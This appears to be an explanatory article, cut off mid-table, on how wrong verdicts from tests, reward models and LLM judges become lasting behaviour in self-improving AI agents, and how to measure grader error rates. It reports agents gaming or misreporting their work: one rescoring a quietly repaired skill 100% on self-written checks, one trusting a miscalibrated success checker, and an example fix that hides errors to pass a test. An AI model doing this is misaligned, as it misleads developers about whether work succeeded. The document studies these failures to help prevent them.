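# How errors in automated graders and reward models spread into the behaviour of long-running AI agents

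## How one verdict becomes lasting behaviour

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running code, searching files or calling other software, until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Many agents start every task from the same state. A persistent agent carries something from one task to later ones, either in its model's numerical weights or in text and code stored outside the model. It can therefore improve without an engineer rewriting it, but something has to decide which of its past work was good. This is usually a grader, which is any automatic system that scores an agent's work. A verdict is the grader's score or pass/fail decision on one piece of work.

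The agent runs in a loop. It attempts a task, a grader returns a verdict, an update step changes the agent's weights or stored material according to that verdict, and the changed agent attempts the next task. No step requires human review, and the update step handles wrong verdicts the same way as right ones. Attackers can also plant false material in an agent's memory, but the loop produces errors even without them.

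The loop is older than language-model agents. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making actions that earn reward more probable. Where nobody could write down a formula for the reward, researchers trained a second model on people's preferences between outputs and used its predictions as the reward. This kind of training needs access to the weights and a lot of computation. In 2023 several groups kept the loop but stored what the agent learned as text instead of updating the weights. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a short reflection after each failed attempt and added it to the prompt for the next try at the same task. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent for the game Minecraft that writes small programs and keeps each one that passes a check by GPT-4. Reflexion's reflections served one task at a time. Zhao, Huang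 and colleagues (2023) removed that limit in *ExpeL*, where the agent collects past runs, derives general insights from them and uses both in new tasks. A practical reason they gave for working in text was that users could reach the strongest models of the time mainly through a programming interface, without access to the weights.

### What a grader compares the work with

Graders differ in what they hold the work up against, and that largely determines which mistakes they make.

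| Grader | What it compares the work with | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The outputs or behaviour that the tests specify | The tests leave out the case that matters, or a test is itself wrong |
| Answer checker | A reference answer, often by exact match | A correct answer has an unexpected form |
| Reward model | Patterns in the human preferences used to train it | The work has the look of preferred answers without their substance |
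| LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade) | The task description and the judge's own knowledge, often with no reference answer | The judge has the same blind spot as the agent |

The first two are verifiers, which are graders that check work against a reference answer, an executable test or a proof. A verifier is only as good as what it checks against, and agents sometimes write the tests themselves. In the programming experiments of Shinn and colleagues, the model generated up to six unit tests per problem and then used them to judge its own code. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, one of their graders was a simple rule that signalled failure when the agent repeated an action more than three times and got the same response, or took more than 30 actions. That rule can detect that an agent is stuck, but not whether it reached the goal.

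Self-written tests are especially weak when the agent writes them after seeing the result. *AEVAL* (2026), a study of testing for agent skills, describes a deployed skill that failed on its first run because a configuration entry was missing. The agent quietly repaired the skill, ran it again and scored it 100% on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. The developer needed to know whether the released version worked, but the score applied only to the repaired copy.

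Good references are also scarce where agents do real work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark comes with known answers, tests or database queries to execute, but an agent in use usually has to store its experience before anyone knows whether it succeeded. The usual substitute is a grade from the agent itself or a closely related model.

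### Where a verdict leaves a trace

A verdict can outlast its task in four places. The first is the model's weights. Reinforcement learning on verdicts, or fine-tuning on the attempts that passed, makes the accepted outputs more probable. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of self-training, which changes weights using known answers, filters, comparisons or rewards, from verbal memory, which does not change them. A change in weights affects every later task to some degree, and nobody can tell by inspecting the weights which verdict caused it.

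A stored record consists of a past task and what the agent did. When a new task arrives, the system finds the records of the most similar tasks and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. In the experiments in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an agent that answers questions about hospital data received four such examples per task, and an agent that plans a car's path received one.

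A lesson is a general statement that the agent writes from one or more results and reads later. Lessons can affect more tasks than records because the system doesn't have to find a similar past task before using them. Zhao and colleagues put their agent's full list of insights into the prompt for every new task. Because even a successful run can be a poor one and suggest a misleading rule, they also gave each insight a counter that later evidence could raise or lower, and deleted the insight when its counter reached zero.

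Finally, skills are procedures, stored as text or code, that the agent retrieves and applies. Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent indexes each program by a description of what it does and retrieves the five most relevant programs for a new task. New programs can call old ones, so one skill may become part of others.

A system that keeps records, lessons, skills or updates needs a gate, a check that decides which ones stay. The gate is often just the grader's verdict. Each of the four can also feed into the others. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for robots that improve from their own experience, agents keep a library of code skills and written memories between tasks. In one mode, the agent also collects runs of its own control programs and uses them to fine-tune a separate robot-control model, so a fault in a stored skill can reach that model's weights.

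### Two kinds of wrong verdict, and two patterns

A false pass accepts bad work. For example, a program that miscalculates dates in leap years can pass all its tests if none of them includes a leap year. A false fail rejects good work. Voyager's checker made this error when it did not recognise spider string in the agent's inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

A grader's false-pass rate is the share of bad work it accepts, and its false-fail rate is the share of good work it rejects. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors, so graders are also measured by precision (the share of accepted work that is correct) and J (1 minus the sum of the two rates).

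The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the work is right or wrong, not on how the agent did it. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies an ordinary source of such errors: results come back late and out of order, so the system attaches one attempt's outcome to another attempt's record. If 70% of the attempts in a large batch succeed, a failed attempt that receives another attempt's outcome has about a 70% chance of being marked as a pass, whatever the agent did in it.

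A systematic error recurs on the same kind of work, so an agent can learn from it. LLM judges have a documented tendency to favour long answers, and an agent trained on their verdicts can learn to pad its answers. Random errors have no such pattern for the agent to learn, and they partly cancel over many verdicts on similar work. This cancelling protects training more than stored material, because a stored record may rest on a single verdict. If that verdict was a random false pass, the record stays in the store until something removes it.

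### One false pass, followed through

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program that exports customer data but crashes whenever a customer has no postcode. A proper fix would leave the postcode blank and export the rest of the record. Instead, the agent makes the program catch every error and return an empty file. The only test runs the export on a customer without a postcode and checks that nothing crashes, so the grader passes the fix.

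If the system trains on this verdict, the update makes the whole attempt more likely, including the step that hides the error. Nothing in the update restricts the habit to exports or postcodes. One verdict among many thousands will barely change the weights, but a test suite that passes attempts with hidden errors will keep passing them, and training on each one strengthens the habit.

The stored attempt has no effect until a similar task arrives, such as an import that crashes on a missing telephone number. The system then shows the agent its earlier repair as an example of success. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, which they call experience-following. This tendency is the reason for keeping records, but it applies equally to bad ones. If the copied repair passes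 another weak test, the store will hold two bad examples instead of one.

Written as a lesson, the same result might read: "When incomplete data causes a crash, catch the error and return an empty result." This leaves out the postcode, the particular program and, most importantly, the fact that only one thin test supported the rule. An agent that reads it later has no sign that the rule is doubtful, and may apply it to payroll or medical data.

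Saving the mistake as a skill makes it even easier to reuse. The agent saves its error-catching wrapper as a procedure for making data programs robust, and later programs call it. The next tester sees a program that runs without reporting an error, with the fault one level deeper in the code. Testing a skill before keeping it catches only the faults that the test cases cover. In *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a study of skills for medical agents, an agent using a revised skill answered all 13 validation cases correctly, but then got five test cases wrong that had been answered correctly before the revision. The revised skill used "greater than" for both categories in a threshold rule, although the source used "less than" for one of them. This error was one cause, but in some of the failures the agent had not opened the body of the skill or had misapplied other rules.

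The export program is invented, but Wang and colleagues documented a real chain of this kind in their robotics experiments. In one condition, the agent practised without an outside judge and had to build its own success detector. In one run, Claude Opus 5 calibrated a checker for object placement on sixteen episodes. Only three were failures, and in all three nothing had moved, so the checker had no example of an object that moved to the wrong place. It later marked 699 attempts as successes and was wrong on 91% of them. The agent also stopped when the checker reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. It then saved the verdict in memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

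That run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The size of the damage is uncertain because there were only three runs, and two runs of another model with identical settings ended 20.9 points apart in the same experiments. The route from a badly calibrated grader to inherited belief is clear, however, because the researchers could follow it in the run itself.

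### What a false fail takes away

A false fail mostly keeps good work from being learned or saved. Training makes a good method less probable or never reinforces it, and a gate discards a sound record. In Voyager, an agent that is still stuck after four rounds of rewriting moves on to another task, so a working program that never satisfies the checker does not enter the library unless the agent returns to the task later.

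Shinn and colleagues preferred false fails to false passes for their design. After a false fail, the agent gets another try and may notice that the test is wrong, whereas a false pass ends the attempt and submits bad code. This reasoning fits an agent that retries one task, but it applies less well to a persistent agent. After a false fail, the agent writes a reflection explaining a failure that did not happen, and if that reflection is stored, it can steer the agent away from a correct method for a long time.

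An agent can also lose good material that it has already been using. Xiong and colleagues observed that an LLM judge with little knowledge of the task sometimes removed helpful records from memory. Useful skills can also be retired, or removed from storage because results suggest that they don't help, even when every verdict is correct. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen after a run of bad luck if a system judges skills on too few trials. An operator will find such losses harder to notice than false passes, because a bad skill is still there to read, but the effect of a missing one looks like the agent finding a task difficult.

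### Why the same mistake costs more inside a loop

If a grader wrongly passes ten of a hundred pieces of work in a one-off evaluation, the reported success rate is ten percentage points too high, but the agent does not change. Anyone who finds the error can correct the grader and rescore the work.

In a learning loop, the agent learns from the ten false passes, so the next hundred tasks test an agent that those errors helped to shape. The tasks themselves may also differ, because verdicts often determine when the agent stops trying and what it attempts next. If the same grader scores the second round with the same blind spot, the scores can rise while the work gets worse. Correcting the grader at that point fixes future verdicts but leaves the agent's existing weights, records, lessons and skills unchanged.

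Asadolahi and colleagues give a formula for part of this in agents that keep scored records. A record's influence is π × τ, where π is the probability that the agent retrieves it and τ is how much the agent trusts it once retrieved. An inflated score can raise either factor. If retrieval favours high scores, scoring worthless records b instead of 0 multiplies their total influence by up to e^(b/T), where a higher T makes retrieval depend less on the score. When b and T are both 0.5, the limit is about 2.7. If retrieval depends only on similarity, π stays the same, but an agent that sees the inflated score beside a record may still trust the record more. The result holds only to the extent that agents weigh records by their scores, which is an assumption of the proof.

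Yu and colleagues tested whether disturbances during learning do lasting damage or only confuse agents momentarily. They let agents build up skills under four kinds of ordinary disturbance, then froze the skills and tested them on new, clean tasks. Any loss on these tasks had to come from what the agents had learned. Across three learning methods and two language models, learning under disturbance kept between 25.5% and 42.1% of the gain from undisturbed learning, depending on the disturbance. Only one of the four, swapping outcomes, corrupts verdicts. On average it did about as much harm as disturbing the agents' instructions and working material, even though every attempt had run normally and every original score was correct. The losses were modest in absolute terms because undisturbed learning added only 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points.

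## Measuring a grader's errors before an agent learns from it

The success checker in the robotics experiments had encountered only three failures before it went on to accept hundreds of failed attempts. Three failures are too few to show much about a checker's error rate, because one that wrongly accepts 60% of bad attempts still has a 6% chance of rejecting all three. An operator can learn far more by running the grader on work of known quality before the agent learns from its verdicts.

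### Counting both kinds of error

To measure a grader's errors, the operator runs it on attempts that people, or a more reliable check, have already sorted into good and bad. The false-pass rate is the share of bad attempts the grader passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of good attempts it fails.

In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether tool-using agents comply with policies, human annotators found violations in 42 of 207 cases. An LLM judge missed only 4 of the 42, a false-pass rate of about 10%, but it also reported violations in 121 of the 165 clean cases, a false-fail rate of 73%. J is therefore only 0.17. A developer who measured only the share of violations caught, about 90%, would have greatly overrated the judge.

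The number of known-bad items needed to measure a grader's false-pass rate depends on how small a rate the operator has to rule out. If a grader wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad work, it has a (1 − f)^n chance of making no mistakes on n independent bad items. That chance drops below 5% once f exceeds roughly 3/n. A grader that rejects all of 300 known-bad items therefore has a false-pass rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, while a clean result on 30 items only rules out rates above about 10%. If the grader makes some errors, the 95% margin of error on the observed rate f is roughly 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). An observed false-pass rate of 20% has a margin of about eight percentage points with 100 bad items and about five with 250.

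These figures assume that items are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, reports a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 300 bad attempts, eight per question, carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. If the grader passed none of them, the upper bound on its false-pass rate would be near 5% instead of 1%.

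The bad items should come from the agent that will learn from the grader. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the relevant rate as how often the verifier accepts the worker's actual errors. Defects that a tester plants in sound work are easier to collect, but they may also be easier to spot. Error rates measured on a different agent are also a poor substitute, because a judge's errors can depend on the step-by-step records it reads. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that these rates cannot in general be carried from one agent to another. Measurements on the same agent can also become outdated as it improves. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of wrong answers that a judge without a reference rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. If that judge accepted 90% of good answers throughout, its J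 would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07.

The labels contain mistakes too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that an existing benchmark's human annotators had marked as successes, and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the task required an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent had found a phone screenshot.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. Its annotators sort each recorded failure into one of four groups: the agent really failed, the checker rejected a good result, the task was impossible as set, or there is not enough evidence to tell. Two language models from different companies independently labelled 150 runs and disagreed on 74 of them, so neither would have been a safe source of labels by itself. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and a sample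 of 30 on which the models had agreed.

### From error rates to precision

A grader's error rates do not show how much of the accepted work is correct, because that also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let p be the agent's true success rate, TPR the share of good work that the grader accepts (1 minus the false-fail rate) and FPR the false-pass rate. Good work that passes makes up p·TPR of all attempts, and bad work that passes makes up (1 − p)·FPR. Precision is the good part of everything that passes:

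precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones. If an agent succeeds on 300 of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 270 of the correct attempts and 140 of the 700 incorrect ones. It judges 830 attempts correctly, for an accuracy of 83%, but only 270 of the 410 attempts it accepts are correct, or 66%. On harder tasks, where the agent succeeds 5% of the time, the same judge accepts 45 correct attempts and 190 incorrect ones out of 1,000. Its accuracy is still about 80%, but only 19% of the attempts it accepts are correct.

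The formula also gives how accurate a grader must be for a given task. The odds that an accepted attempt is correct equal p/(1 − p) multiplied by TPR/FPR, and 90% precision means odds of 9 to 1. With TPR at 0.9, the false-pass rate must be at most about 4% if the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and at most about 0.5% if it succeeds 5% of the time. Confirming a rate of 0.5% requires testing the grader on about 570 known-bad items with no false passes. Accepting more good work helps much less, since raising TPR from 0.9 to 1 on the harder tasks only lifts precision from 19% to 21%.

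Accuracy is misleading when most work falls in one class, because a grader can often be right by chance. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, an automatic check found 20.9% of 1,917 answers to be supported by the agent's tool results, and an LLM judge found 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but two graders passing answers at random at those rates would agree on about 75%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges in live transaction systems, cites earlier work in which judges recognised fewer than 25% of errors, but class imbalance inflated their accuracy.

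An operator can also estimate precision on live work by checking a random sample of the runs the grader accepted. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a system that generates training data for agents that operate graphical interfaces. People checked 100 runs that its LLM verifier had accepted and confirmed 87, which puts precision between 79.0% and 92.2% with 95% confidence. This estimate holds only for that mix of tasks and that agent's success rate, and it doesn't measure how many good runs the verifier rejected.

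An operator can estimate both error rates by sampling rejected work as well as accepted work. Suppose the judge above accepts 410 of 1,000 attempts, and the operator checks 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones at random. If 66 of the accepted and 5 of the rejected attempts are good, then about 270 of all the accepted attempts are good and 140 are bad, while about 30 of the rejected attempts are good and 560 are bad. These counts match the judge's TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.2. The estimate of false fails is rough, because with 5 good attempts in a sample of 100, the true share of good work among the rejections could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

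### Retrying until the grader accepts

Many agents retry after a rejection until something passes. If every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, retrying makes an accepted result more likely but does not make that result more likely to be correct. With p at 0.05 and the judge from the example, there is a 93% chance that something passes within ten attempts, and 81% of accepted results are wrong.

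Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this sets a limit on accuracy that more computation cannot raise. Even with unlimited retries, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its accepted solutions that are correct. They generated many solutions to two sets of programming exercises, graded them with the original unit tests, and then ran much larger hidden test suites to see which accepted solutions were correct. The limit was lower for weaker models, and for some it was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. The precision formula predicts part of this result, since a lower success rate reduces precision even when the tests accept the same fraction of every model's wrong solutions.

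Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, so precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, falls with retries. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B: 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. In the model, the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Precision is 84% on the first attempt. Most easy tasks have a solution accepted on that attempt, so only 17% of the tasks left to retry are easy, and precision drops to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third.

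With these values, an agent that makes one attempt per task gets 56% of the tasks right and 11% wrong, and leaves 33% without an accepted solution. If it retries until every task has one, it ends with 72% right and 28% wrong, so the retries add slightly more wrong solutions than right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass does. When Stroebl and colleagues set that harm at four times the value of a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when computation cost nothing. A persistent agent may have reason to stop even earlier, because it can reuse a wrongly accepted solution many times.

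The researchers used tests written by people and assumed that these tests never reject correct code. Tests written by language models might behave differently. The larger test suites also needed checking. The researchers removed 28 tasks on which every solution that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, mainly because of a bug in how that suite compared large numbers.

### When the judge has no reference answer

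Gates that accept or reject an agent's new skills or lessons often rely on an LLM judge alone, with no tests or reference answers. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies what limits such a judge. In this study, the agent's weights stay fixed while an optimiser rewrites the agent's skill document, and a gate keeps a new version only if it scores better than the current one.

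In this model, the judge answers the question itself and passes the agent's answer if the two match. The judge's competence, c, is the probability that its answer is correct, and k is the number of possible answers. If the agent is right, the judge passes the answer with probability c, so TPR = c. If the agent is wrong, the judge passes the answer only when it makes the same mistake. Assuming the judge's errors are independent of the agent's and spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, FPR = (1 − c)/(k − 1).

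Chen and colleagues measure the judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a pass/fail score, AUC is ½(1 + TPR − FPR), which is the same as (1 + J)/2. Substituting the two rates gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions has c = 0.6 and k = 4. It passes 60% of correct answers and 13.3% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.73. Its ratio of TPR to FPR is 4.5, the same as for the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Both judges therefore have a precision of 66% when the agent succeeds 30% of the time, although this one accepts fewer answers.

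The AUC exceeds 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k. At c = 1/k, the judge solves questions no better than by guessing and passes right and wrong answers equally often. With free-text answers, two independent mistakes rarely produce the same text, so k is effectively unlimited and the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2.

Real judges will usually do worse than the formula predicts, because random noise in the scores pulls the AUC towards 0.5 and models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. If all of this judge's errors fell on the wrong option that the agent had chosen, its false-pass rate would be 40% and its AUC 0.60. With c = 0.4, the same overlap would lower the AUC to 0.40, which is worse than guessing, even though c is well above 1/4. A useful gate therefore needs a judge with competence above 1/k, but that alone is not enough.

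A judge given a reference answer still relies partly on its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers in several question sets and had judges grade the same candidate answers against the replacements. On one set, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 64.2% with random replacements, but only from 96.3% to 92.8% with plausible ones. The judge apparently used its own knowledge instead of the reference when the reference looked wrong.

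#### Why difficult questions distort the AUC

An ordinary AUC can be high even if the judge never reads the answers. For example, an agent might get 90 of 100 easy questions right and 10 of 100 hard ones. A judge that passes every answer to an easy question and fails every answer to a hard one would then pass 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Its AUC would be 0.90, even though it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

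Chen and colleagues therefore also calculate a within-question AUC, which compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. This is closer to what the gate does, which is compare two versions of a skill on the same questions. On factual questions, the AUC of Claude Sonnet as judge fell from 0.86 to 0.74 when calculated this way.

#### Measuring the judge without giving it control

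The researchers recorded the judge's scores during real optimisation runs while a verifier with the correct answers made every decision. If the judge had influenced which skills survived, later skills would have produced different answers, and the measurement would have mixed the judge's quality with the effects of its earlier mistakes. An early version showed the judge only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, without its text. The judge's AUC was at chance solely because it had nothing to assess.

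On research mathematics, Sonnet solved 26.7% of five-option questions, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The formula's upper limit on AUC at that accuracy is 0.54, and the within-question AUC was 0.49. On factual questions, Sonnet solved 56.7%, which gives a limit of 0.78, and the AUC was 0.74. One of the five combinations of judge and task exceeded its limit. Claude Haiku reached 0.79 on graduate-level science questions, where the predicted limit was 0.69, but that task had only one answer per question, so the researchers could not remove the effect of difficulty. Four judges from other model families showed the same broad pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 on the mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on the factual questions, although these values were also not corrected for difficulty.

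A published benchmark score is a poor stand-in for c. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84.0% when the researchers counted only the questions it finished, and 62.6% when they counted unfinished ones as unsolved. On a similar but less widely circulated set, it was 54.7%. A difference between the two sets may explain part of the last drop, but most of the gap between 84.0% and 54.7% came from leaving out questions on which the judge ran out of space.

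#### What happened when the judge controlled the gate

Chen and colleagues then used judges to select which skill revisions to keep, and compared these judges with a verifier and a random gate. A judge passed the screen if the confidence interval of its within-question AUC lay above 0.5.

| Task | Gate | Final score | Harmful revisions accepted | Helpful revisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
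| Factual questions | Verifier | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed the screen | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed the screen | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual questions | Random | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed the screen | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

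The screen predicted the kind of error a judge would make, but not the agent's final score. The judge that passed accepted no harmful revisions but rejected many helpful ones, while both judges that failed accepted harmful revisions. Yet the agent with the judge that passed had the lowest average score on the factual questions, below even the random gate, although individual runs overlapped. On mathematics, the agent scored clearly worse with that judge than with random decisions. Each condition had only two or three runs, so the score differences are rough.

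The theory applies to questions with a single correct answer that a judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. It does not cover essays or design work, which have no fixed k and are not simply right or wrong. The formula underestimates the judge when checking is easier than solving, for example when a wrong unit shows that an answer is incorrect. The experiments do not establish whether a judge that passes the screen stays reliable over a long run in which the agent adapts to its verdicts.

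### How often real graders err

Even carefully reviewed test suites reject a lot of good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports, with hidden tests that check whether a model's change fixes the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One suite imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so valid fixes without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description had not requested.

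These flaws mostly cause false fails. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it selected because a model often failed them. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500 tasks in the benchmark. This selection also makes the audit a poor way to find false passes, because those are recorded as successes. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate audit that searched for false passes. In that audit, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure measures how many tasks make a false pass possible, and an ordinary agent will produce one less often.

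OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Agents supervised by humans investigated these and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%), and OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Overly strict tests and requirements missing from the prompt cause false fails. Tests that check too little of the requested feature cause false passes. The agents found such tests to be the most common issue in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers found this in 9.4%. The two reviews differed more on this category than on any other, which suggests that automated audits can miss a good part of the false passes.

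Answer checkers also err mainly by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept in mathematics are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, often with an unexpected format or notation. LLM judges more often err by accepting incorrect responses, though not always. The table applies the precision formula to four measured graders, assuming the agent succeeds 30% of the time. The first three rows use rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

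| Grader | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | J | Precision at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
| LLM verifier, same mathematics problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 52% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 93% |
| LLM judge in *PROBE* | 10% | 73% | 0.17 | 55% |

The LLM verifier and the reward model have similar values of J, but nearly half of what the verifier accepts is wrong, compared with 7% for the reward model. An operator who stores accepted work as examples would have good reason to prefer the reward model, even though it discards far more correct work. Its advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting text.

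A grader's accuracy also depends on what it can inspect. For *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of software environments for computer-using agents, people judged an agent's work on 120 tasks. Using the same checklist, a programmed verifier agreed with them on 113 tasks and an LLM judge on 95. The verifier read the exact state of the application after the agent had finished, while the judge had to infer it from partial evidence such as a narrow view of a terminal. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. Adding more judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine leading models whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

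### When a judge's strictness shifts

An LLM judge's error rates can depend on what comes before the task in its prompt. Developers often have the same model check work and then repair the faults it reports. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether a finished exchange of this kind affects the model's next verdict on a different problem. They used mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so every error the model reported was a false fail. They kept the text of the new task identical.

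The earlier check and repair lowered the false-fail rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length. The rate fell in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instruction. The models became more lenient, but the researchers could not detect any improvement in the models' ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

For Ministral-3-14B, the strictest of the three, the false-fail rate fell from 69.1% with no earlier exchange to 62.6% after a repair, while the false-pass rate rose from 3.1% to 4.3%. J improved from 0.28 to 0.33, but for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, the change in error rates would lower precision from 81% to 79%. The change can therefore help an operator who wants to keep more good work, but slightly hurt one who wants to keep failed work out of the store.

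The effect also persisted in the two models that the researchers retested with step-by-step reasoning switched on, with a change of 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points from a false-fail rate of about 6%. But it is not universal. Mazaheri and Mazaheri selected models whose verdicts respond to changes in framing, and one of the two models they excluded became stricter after a repair. An operator can avoid the problem by giving the judge a fresh context for every verdict. Otherwise, the operator has to measure the judge's error rates in the same context that the gate will use. The prompt needs the same care, because *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of 18,240 safety judgments, found that judges became more lenient when the prompt described the consequences of their verdicts.

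*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a newer version of a judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, and may also rank the same work differently or lose the ability to tell good from bad. Rankings of whole systems can be more stable than scores. When *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, switched from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.6-sol as judge, the two agreed on 80.6% to 92.1% of individual items, and the main ranking of models changed less than their scores did. A stable ranking does little to protect a gate with a fixed pass mark, because the gate depends on the scores.

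To detect such changes, the operator can have the judge regrade a fixed set of work, known as anchors, at intervals. If the anchors' scores move, the judge has changed, since the work is the same. If only the scores of new work move, the agent or its tasks have probably changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested this method by instructing a judge to reserve its top score for flawless work, and by making smaller changes towards leniency. Detecting a subtle change took about 200 anchors.

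The operator can also use the anchors to decide what to do before a new judge grades anything the agent will learn from. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends adjusting the new scores only if their overall level has moved. If the order of the anchors has changed, the operator should regrade the old work with the new judge, because no single adjustment can restore the previous ranking. If the new judge can no longer tell the anchors apart, the operator should not use its scores.

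## Training a model on verdicts that are sometimes wrong

An operator who has measured a grader's error rates can partly predict how training on its verdicts will affect a model. If the errors are random and the grader is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one, training should still improve the model, only more slowly. Experiments on short mathematics and coding tasks mostly support this prediction, but its conditions may not hold for a working agent.

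### One training step

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each task, the model produces a group of attempts, often eight, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, so it is positive for attempts that did better than the average and negative for those that did worse. The update makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the text of those with a negative one.

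If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass has an advantage of 0.625 and each fail has −0.375. If all eight receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If one of the three passes was false, the update strengthens that wrong answer as much as each of the two right ones. A single update can therefore teach a mistake, but training depends on the average over many updates.

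### What random errors do to the signal

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A grader with a false-pass rate of FPR gives a wrong answer an average reward of FPR. It gives a right answer an average of 1 minus the false-fail rate, which is the same as FPR + J. One formula covers both:

expected reward = FPR + J·r*

If the model succeeds with probability p, the group's average reward is FPR + J·p in expectation. Subtracting it removes the constant FPR and leaves

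expected advantage = J·(r* − p)

With a perfect grader, the learning signal would be r* − p, so random errors multiply it by J. The table shows the result for a model that succeeds 30% of the time.

| Grader | J | Average advantage of a right answer | Average advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
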